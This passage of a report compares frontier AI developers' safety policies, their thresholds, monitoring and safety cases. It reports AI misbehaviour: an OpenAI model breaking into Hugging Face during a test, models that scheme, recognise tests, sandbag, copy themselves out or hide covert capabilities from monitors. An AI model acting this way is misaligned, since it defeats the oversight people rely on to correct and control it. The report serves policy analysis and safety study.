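So at the usual 95 percent confidence, the test can only rule out success rates above about 0.6 percent, and an attacker who made 1,000 similar attempts could still expect up to six useful answers. Whether this counts as sufficiently minimised depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before someone notices, and on how much one answer helps. OpenAI tells its staff to choose a passing level for each safeguard, but version 2 doesn't include those levels or specify how strict they should be.

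OpenAI sometimes publishes such measurements. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes tests in which automated attackers tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which others could use to train a copy without the safeguards. The attackers succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a big improvement, but without a passing level set in advance, an outsider can't tell whether either result is good enough.

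The gap is worse for misalignment. One argument OpenAI accepts is that a model has good values, and the possible evidence it lists includes tests by specialists and a clean record in earlier models. Stein-Perlman replies that a scheming model (one that hides its aims while pursuing them) could behave well in every test and take a catastrophic action only rarely once deployed. More testing of the same kind would not help much if the model can tell when it is being tested. He has more hope for arguments based on oversight and restricted permissions, which don't require trusting the model, though he expects OpenAI's evidence for those to be flawed too.

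Stein-Perlman makes a similar complaint about capability tests. OpenAI admits that its results are a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but showing that a model is *not* too dangerous takes an upper bound. A company could get one by adding a safety buffer for better methods that people might discover later, but version 2 mentions no such buffer. Version 2 also weakened outside checking. In the first version, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit the results, a promise Stein-Perlman says it ignored. In the second, OpenAI promises outside tests only when it decides that a release warrants them.

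### Rewriting the rules

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Constantin dates most of the framework to December 2023, though the April 2025 version changed both the categories and the thresholds. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and the company thought Astra might be at the Critical level. The model that escaped was not being monitored because the company had underestimated what it could do, according to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Any policy that adds protections only as capability rises has this weakness, because a developer that underestimates a model will apply too few protections.

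OpenAI now monitors much more of what its models do during development. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or piece of a word. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the work.

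The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI requires it for training and tests that involve tools on any model at least as capable as its Sol model. Even if everyone meets their targets, a model could keep operating for up to an hour after the first sign of trouble, which is a long time for software that can attack other computers.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already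 use safety cases.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists what OpenAI thinks such a case should cover. Developers should avoid rewarding "reward hacking", where a model collects the reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. They should measure whether models recognise tests, and set limits beyond which a run cannot go ahead. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, since that could teach the model to hide its intentions. Developers should also have their own models attack the sandboxes to find weak points, keep records that nobody can alter, and have a system that automatically pauses a run when it detects danger. An automatic pause would reduce the delay in the August procedure.

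These proposals are the closest OpenAI has come to answering Stein-Perlman. A safety case has to argue that the risk is low *enough*, the step he found missing, and the limits on test awareness address his worry about models that behave well only when watched. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practices. It also admits that making safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation will be difficult, because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of capability. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave internal and external deployment to other rules.

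### Research, internal use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers the rest of a model's life cycle, which it divides into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Four layers of protection apply across these stages: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring.

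During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says that frontier models in training no longer have access to the live internet and that several layers of isolation separate them from other systems. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each need to build their own off switch. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, so the total response time also depends on how quickly monitoring detects a problem.

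Containment becomes weaker once staff start using a model in their work, because they can connect it to the wider internet and to the company's code and internal messages. OpenAI then relies more on alignment and live monitoring, and watches especially for models that bypass restrictions or send confidential information to places they shouldn't. The internal review may therefore be the last chance to find a misaligned model before it has access to the company's own systems. External deployment adds the risk of misuse by a very large number of people.

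OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders examine some of this evidence. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors and said their first assessments would complement its safety cases. One assessor, Apollo Research, studies deception by AI models and is sending a team of six for four months. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

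These claims are much more specific than "sufficiently minimize". Apollo can publish conclusions OpenAI dislikes, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi praised the choice of assessors but pointed out that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

The thresholds themselves may change too. In its 30 November essay on human control, OpenAI proposed that every frontier developer should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. It would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

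*exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)*

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other tests.

Perplexity is easy to measure, and it would let a developer set limits on general ability before anyone has analyzed a particular threat. But companies could compare scores fairly only if they tested their models on the same text and counted tokens the same way. Further training can also make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity, so OpenAI would still need something like the tracked categories. It wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models.

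## How does Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy work?

Anthropic has changed its policy more drastically than OpenAI has. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level. In February 2026, it replaced that version with a complete rewrite, version 3.0, which it has since revised four times. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest.

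The current policy has fewer fixed rules. Anthropic describes four capability thresholds and sets itself safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence.

### What Anthropic promises on its own

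Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace of development.

The policy makes three promises that depend on Anthropic's competitors, two of which could require a delay. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their safety. Third, if a competitor introduces a significantly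 better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything. Neither promise to delay applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is probably the most likely situation in a race. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Anthropic used to organise the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. In the first version, the levels also graded the models. Anthropic now uses the term only for protections it already has. Its ASL-3 protections include classifiers that block help with weapons, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and extra security for the model weights. Anthropic decided that lists of controls were "overly rigid" for future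 models, so it prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover.

This is more flexible, but it gives outsiders less to check. Zvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy now rests mainly on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good safety argument. It thinks third parties should eventually judge the arguments, probably under national regulation.

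### The four thresholds

| Threshold | What the AI could do | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the whole industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with catastrophic potential | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model |
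| Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Apply such protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | A similar argument that also covers well-funded attackers |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on it and give it access to sensitive systems | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
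| Automated research | Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers | Complete ambitious security projects, monitor all critical AI development and get outside review of its Risk Reports | Strong arguments covering misuse by states, abuse by insiders (including the chief executive) and dangerous goals in the models |

Anthropic defines the CB-2 threshold most precisely. It specifies a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, but lacks a kind of specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world. It also specifies a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic has lowered the bar for severity since February, when it described this threat as damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The CB-1 threshold is vaguer. Anthropic doesn't say how much help is "significant", or to how many people,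 which is also Stein-Perlman's complaint about OpenAI's biological threshold.

Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cybersecurity, which is one of OpenAI's three tracked categories. Its misalignment threshold is unusual because it depends partly on how people use a model. The same model could be below the threshold when used as a customer chatbot and above it when used as an agent that writes most of a company's code.

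### When does AI research count as automated?

Anthropic has had trouble defining the research threshold and has reworded it twice since February. It reaches the threshold if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It can also reach it through "dramatic acceleration", which requires AI progress to be twice as fast as before, with automated research plausibly a substantial cause.

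Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computation and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The combined gain is ninefold, so at double the rate it would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Shah and colleagues use estimates that imply an elevenfold gain each year, which would become more than 120-fold at double the rate. Making every researcher twice as productive might not double the rate, because progress also depends on chips, and good ideas get harder to find.

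The new rate must be double what Anthropic would otherwise have expected, and also double the fastest progress it has seen without much help from AI over at least three model generations. Suppose that fastest earlier rate was 15 points a year on an index of AI ability. If models now improve by 30 points a year and AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase, Anthropic would count that as dramatic acceleration, as long as the trend seemed likely to speed up further. It would not count the same rate if the increase came from buying more chips and hiring more people.

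The July revision deals with a harder case, in which progress stays at 15 points a year but staff estimate that it would have fallen to 7 without AI tools. AI has roughly doubled the rate relative to that estimate, yet Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because whatever is slowing progress might keep cancelling out the help from AI, preventing runaway growth.

That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch recursive self-improvement. But a company in this position would already depend on AI for about half its progress, which makes the misalignment threshold more important. The estimate of 7 points would also be uncertain, because nobody can rerun the year without AI. METR's estimate from inside Anthropic, for example, ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, which is wide enough to support arguments either way.

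In its August Risk Report, Anthropic judged that progress had not yet doubled and rated the risk from automated research as low. It was less confident than before, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The judgement matters because neither of Anthropic's two promises to delay applies until a model is "highly capable", which Anthropic defines as having crossed the research threshold.

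### The Roadmap

The Roadmap is meant to make different parts of the company work on safety when commercial deadlines compete for their time. Anthropic calls its contents public goals rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade itself on them openly. As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic listed five:

- By 15 December 2026, publish a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators.
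- By 1 January 2027, build a system that investigates misuse with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks.
- By 1 January 2027, keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.
- By 15 January 2027, publish options for governments to control the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to.
- By 1 July 2027, complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements.

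The clearest success so far is in red-teaming, in which testers attack a company's own safeguards. Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with people who had competed for rewards by attacking its biological weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and has not yet published the full account it promises.

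Anthropic has had more difficulty with other goals. It delayed the first phase of two experimental security projects from May to September. One explores research systems cut off from outside networks. By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments to see how much this isolation would reduce productivity, but had done less work on physical security. The other project checks that a model's outputs come from the expected weights, and has already caught one rare, harmless fault.

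Anthropic also retired its goal of upholding Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. It had met several parts of the goal, but had tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routinely running an extra check on its training data, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Anthropic plans to rethink its alignment goals, and until it does, the Roadmap has no dated goal for alignment, even though the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August.

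Anthropic thinks its AI could plausibly cross the research threshold as soon as early 2027, several months before it aims to complete the security improvements.

### A safety argument in eight claims

A system card accompanies a new model, while a Risk Report covers the company's models and practices as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must include in the report every publicly deployed model and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier reports covered. It must also estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and disclose noteworthy departures from the practices described in the previous report.

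The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and describes the situation as of 15 July. Its section on misalignment deals mainly with Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable internal model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2.

Anthropic considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could make a later catastrophe more likely. The model could deliberately do poor safety research or sabotage particular projects. It could hide backdoors in code or tamper with the data used to train its successors. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running secretly on Anthropic's own. It could also interfere with research at other AI companies or with decisions in major governments.

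In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company makes eight claims about these dangers:

1. Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. They probably can't undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low. Models have misbehaved in order to complete difficult tasks, but Anthropic hasn't seen them secretly pursue other aims.
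3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across many situations, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, and that Anthropic has missed, is low.
5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. It is only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from the kind in claim 3.
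7. Its eight pathways cover enough of the possible dangers.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

To combine these claims, Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown but limited to certain contexts. For each kind, the risk is roughly

*chance it exists × expected harm if nothing stops it × chance that safeguards fail*

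The total risk is the sum of the three, plus the risk from pathways Anthropic missed (claim 7) and from deliberate misalignment (claim 8). The argument about known misalignment depends on claims 2 and 5, because such misalignment certainly exists. The argument about pervasive misalignment depends mostly on claim 3, because Anthropic is much less sure that it could prevent the resulting harm.

Anthropic gives its ratings in words, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate how the parts interact. If known misalignment has a 0.1 percent chance of causing catastrophe when nothing stops it, and safeguards fail 10 percent of the time, the risk of catastrophe is 0.01 percent. If pervasive misalignment has a 1 percent chance of existing, a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe if it does, and a 40 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, the risk is 0.08 percent. That is eight times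 as high, even though the pervasive misalignment probably doesn't exist.

### How well do the claims hold up?

Anthropic supports claim 3 with four arguments. First, earlier models trained in similar ways showed no such misalignment. Second, when researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to notice, and Anthropic doubts that ordinary training would produce anything as severe. Anthropic became less confident in this second argument after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Third, a model is unlikely to misbehave widely after training without having shown any sign of it during training. Fourth, Anthropic's alignment tests gave the models many opportunities to reveal a problem, and no model showed this kind of misalignment.

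Anthropic considers pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on any one of the arguments, but "very unlikely" based on all of them together. Combining the arguments this way works if they would fail for different reasons, but several of them rely on claim 1, that Anthropic would notice a misaligned model.

Claim 5 also depends partly on noticing. For most reversible harms, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many of them would happen where the company is monitoring, and that it would catch at least one and respond. If monitors catch one attempt in five and a model makes ten independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is

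*1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%*

The chance of catching a single attempt is only 20 percent, so Anthropic makes a separate argument for irreversible harms, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. Deliberately poor work is another exception, because it is hard to tell from an honest failure. Anthropic argues that such work is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that the company might still catch it.

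Anthropic's internal safeguards include sandboxes, code review, classifiers that block dangerous actions, and AI systems that review records of what models did. In late August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended these reviews to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Some of that use presumably went unreviewed when Anthropic wrote the report, which slightly weakens claim 5 for that period.

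Anthropic acknowledges four limitations. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger, which would make earlier models a poor guide. They might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, so good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence. And misalignment limited to certain contexts might be more harmful and harder to find than Anthropic expects.

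The first limitation is the most serious, because a failure of claim 1 would weaken several other claims. In the invented example, if pervasive misalignment had a 10 percent chance of existing instead of 1 percent, and an 80 percent chance of getting past the safeguards instead of 40 percent, the risk would rise from 0.08 percent to 1.6 percent, a factor of twenty. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment, but that provides little reassurance on this point, since a model with covert capabilities could hide them in its review.

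Claim 2 also had a gap because, when Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the records of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK's AI Security Institute.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. According to a news report carried by Webull, it said its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but it chose the more cautious rating because recent incidents in cyber tests had made it less certain. This seems reasonable, because multiplying the factors together doesn't account for the chance that the argument itself is wrong. Anthropic also raised its risk rating for non-novel weapons, though not above low, after discovering that some classifiers had not covered contractors' chats for eleven months, a gap described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon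 filters off*.

### Who checks the argument?

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust need to approve the report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already create.

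Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out information that readers need to judge its conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive an almost unredacted report and can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. METR's October review of the misalignment argument had weaker terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it requested only minor changes.

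Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them receive each report unredacted, and the rest of the regular staff get a version with as few redactions as possible. Until July, all regular staff were supposed to receive the unredacted report, but Anthropic decided some of the information was too sensitive. Staff can report violations anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on what they report. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its safety judgements were right.

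Anthropic has admitted to some violations of its earlier policy. In 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides what the policy means, which makes disputes about its meaning harder to settle. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it "publicly" deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. In *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a critic argues that the company broke an earlier version of this rule by giving Mythos to launch partners weeks before it published the analysis. Anthropic apparently thought the rule applied only once it announced the wider release, to about 40 more organisations. The critic sees no principled reason to count only the second release as public. The current version of the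 policy still doesn't define "publicly".

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, gave version 3.0 a mixed assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks the Roadmap and Risk Reports make Anthropic more transparent, but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting. It would rather have a company be honest about its constraints than retain promises it won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

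Zvi was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first, but the August one changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he praised Anthropic for revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose. His favourable view still depends on the assumption that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

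## What do Google DeepMind and the other developers promise, and how do the thresholds compare?

Google DeepMind still ties most of its thresholds to a set level of security, as Anthropic did before its February 2026 rewrite. But it leaves itself a lot of room to decide how much protection is enough. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on 17 April. The company still listed that version as the newest in late July and used its thresholds in an October report on a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon.

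### Critical and tracked levels

The main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A model at a CCL could increase the risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover harm that would be "significant" but not severe and trigger a lighter version of the same process.

| Area | Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
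| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | CCL | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| The same weapons | TCL | Help the same people enough to create a material risk of significant harm | No set level |
| Cyberattacks | CCL | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
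| Harmful manipulation | CCL (exploratory) | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness | TCL | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google DeepMind can't rule out a serious loss of human control | No set level |
| Acceleration of AI research | CCL | Has already helped make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Level 3 |
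| Automation of AI research | CCL | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Level 4 |

Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which few other developers have. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced it in September 2025, and Google DeepMind still calls the research behind it "nascent". OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework, but the governance document it wrote for its legal duties has a risk tier for harmful manipulation.

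Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold slightly before each CCL, in case a model reaches the CCL before the next full assessment. This is the kind of safety buffer that Stein-Perlman found missing at OpenAI. In the simplest case, the alert should be at

*CCL score − (monthly gain × months until the next assessment)*

If a model would reach the CCL at a score of 80, scores rise by 3 points a month and the next assessment is 4 months away, the alert should be set at 68. If a company left it at 75, a model could reach the CCL between assessments without first setting off the alert. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move its alerts if progress speeds up. It can also move an alert after a model sets it off, provided that staff judge the model to be far from the CCL and the risk acceptable. That is reasonable if the test turned out to be too easy, but it lets the same people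 who receive an alert change the score that triggers it.

Google DeepMind must fully assess a new frontier model before its first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Later versions need a full assessment only if they are more capable in a way that could undermine the reasons for accepting the earlier version's risk. When assessing a model's ability to do AI research, the company can also use records of its own progress as evidence, because outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. By contrast, an attacker seeking help with a weapon might work much harder than the company's testers.

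### Why misalignment and AI research share a category

Google DeepMind used to treat misalignment as a separate, exploratory risk. Version 3.1 of its framework combines it with the risks from AI research, presumably because the threats and safeguards are similar, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a personal assessment by an analyst at the Centre for the Governance of AI. A model that does AI research could tamper with its successors, and someone who stole the model could use it to build more dangerous models.

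The stealth TCL is the lowest threshold in this category. When a model reaches it, Google DeepMind periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, including the risk from "high-risk" internal uses such as building security systems or automating AI research. If the risk is too high, Google DeepMind adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

Google DeepMind can accept the risk if the safeguards are good enough or if the model is very unlikely to have harmful propensities. The argument from propensities is weakest for the models it would apply to, because a model reaches this TCL by being good at understanding its situation and getting around oversight. The GovAI analyst calls this arguably the most important TCL to get right, and complains that its definition is vague and that outsiders can't tell which tests would decide whether a model has reached it.

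Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the stealth TCL without safeguards, according to its summary of the tests, which Zvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The same was true of the CCLs for cyberattacks and weapons, the latter because of the biological information the model could provide.

### How secure, and compared with whom?

The security levels come from RAND, a US research organisation, which grades protection for model weights by the attackers it should stop. Google DeepMind added level 2+, which builds on RAND's level 2 with defences such as background checks and a security team that can respond at any hour, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Level 3 adds measures to prevent anyone from accessing the weights alone, and level 4 isolates the weights further. Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each level but does not commit to the specific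 measures RAND lists.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that could help with cyberattacks, but it recommends a security level designed for weaker attackers. It argues that defenders could also use AI to protect themselves, and that stricter security would hold back innovation too much.

Google DeepMind may also accept security below the recommended level if that security at least matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. It reasons similarly about safeguards against misuse. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with poor safeguards, another release adds less risk.

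This argument is sound for a single release, but how much it justifies depends on how bad the rival's safeguards are. Suppose a rival's safeguards fail against 90 percent of determined attackers and the new model's would fail against 5 percent. If the failures are independent, an attacker who tries both models succeeds with probability

*1 − (0.10 × 0.95) = 90.5%*

If a rival model's safeguards fail 90 percent of the time and a new model's fail independently 5 percent of the time, releasing the new model raises an attacker's chance of success by only half a percentage point. If the rival's safeguards fail only 10 percent of the time, the new model raises that chance from 10 to 14.5 percent, which is hard to dismiss. And if every developer justifies a release by how little risk it adds to what rivals have already released, the least careful developer sets the standard for all. Google DeepMind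 recognises part of this problem, since it says its recommended levels will be effective only if the whole field applies them.

The rules also differ by stage. For a model at a CCL or TCL for misuse, Google DeepMind must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before external release, but not before internal use or further development. It thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to stop its staff from misusing such a model. At the thresholds for AI research and misalignment, high-risk internal use also needs approval. Google DeepMind applies only its security condition to further development, whereas OpenAI also requires safeguards against misuse and misalignment while it develops a Critical model.

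When a model reaches a CCL, the company must support its decision with a safety case. At a TCL, a less formal assessment of the remaining risk is enough.

### Who can say no?

Google DeepMind says almost nothing about who makes these decisions. In its one-paragraph governance section, the company says it has defined responsibilities at all levels and procedures for escalating concerns. Elsewhere it refers to "the appropriate governance function". The GovAI analyst points out that readers can't tell from this who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google DeepMind also involves outside experts only "as needed" and doesn't say what they would see, while Anthropic at least names conditions that require an outside review.

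This is a bigger weakness here than in a policy with firm rules, because someone has to judge whether a rival's security is a fair comparison and whether stricter protection would hold back innovation too much. Outsiders need to know who makes those judgements. The analyst still considers version 3.1 an improvement, mainly because of the TCLs and the stronger security.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and xAI

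Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* does name the company's decision-makers. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a risk level, and either can approve its release after reviewing the remaining risk. The director reports to the Chief AI Officer, who therefore has the main say in judging whether Meta's AI is safe.

Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the abilities that would make them possible. One outcome is the automatic discovery and use of software flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. Another is fraud on a huge scale, in which AI finds victims, wins their trust over long conversations and launders the money. Meta now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such an outcome. In its original framework, it asked whether the model would "uniquely enable" one, which is much harder to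 show, so the new wording should cover more models.

The current version, announced on 8 April in Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), also covers loss of control. Meta asks whether it is losing the ability to test models before release or monitor them in use, rather than trying to list the disasters an uncontrolled AI could cause. This seems a useful way to handle a vague threat, because Meta can check today whether a model recognises tests or disables monitors. Its security promise is less impressive, because at the highest risk level Meta protects model weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

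Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) tracks capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety in the short to medium term. The version that METR compared grades weapons risk from low to critical, depending on whom the model helps. The risk is medium if the model helps someone with a PhD make a known weapon, high if it helps someone with an ordinary science degree do so, and critical if it makes a known weapon much easier to make for someone with little skill. Most other companies use one or two levels for weapons risk.

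Amazon sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. When a model crosses one, the team developing it applies "appropriate safeguards". METR found conditions under which Amazon would halt a release, but none under which it would halt development. For NVIDIA, METR found the reverse. NVIDIA has no capability thresholds of the usual kind and rates a model by its abilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. NVIDIA also lists large-scale unlawful discrimination among its risks.

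xAI has relied more than most on benchmark scores. In August 2025, it planned to deploy a model if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A model that lied 49 percent of the time would have passed. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. xAI (2025) replaced that policy in December with one meant to comply with California law, which kept the two broad categories of malicious use and loss of control. Another version, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June.

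### What the policies have in common

METR published its count of shared elements on 9 December 2025. All twelve policies described safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine said when or how often the company would run tests. About as many set conditions for halting deployment or development. Only seven said the company would try to elicit a model's full capabilities.

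Six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Cohere had four.

METR's count shows which subjects each policy covers, not how strict the policy is. For instance, it includes xAI among the companies with capability thresholds. The count has also quickly become outdated, because at least five of the twelve companies have since issued new versions of their policies. For example, it includes a promise to halt development that Anthropic has since replaced.

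### China

None of METR's twelve companies is Chinese, although Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. The nearest Chinese equivalent is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. A developer can deploy a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. Between the two lines, it should strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment. Beyond the red line, it should suspend deployment, development or both.

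The laboratory also tested leading models from several countries that month. It found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Those models are now old, so the testing method is more informative than the results.

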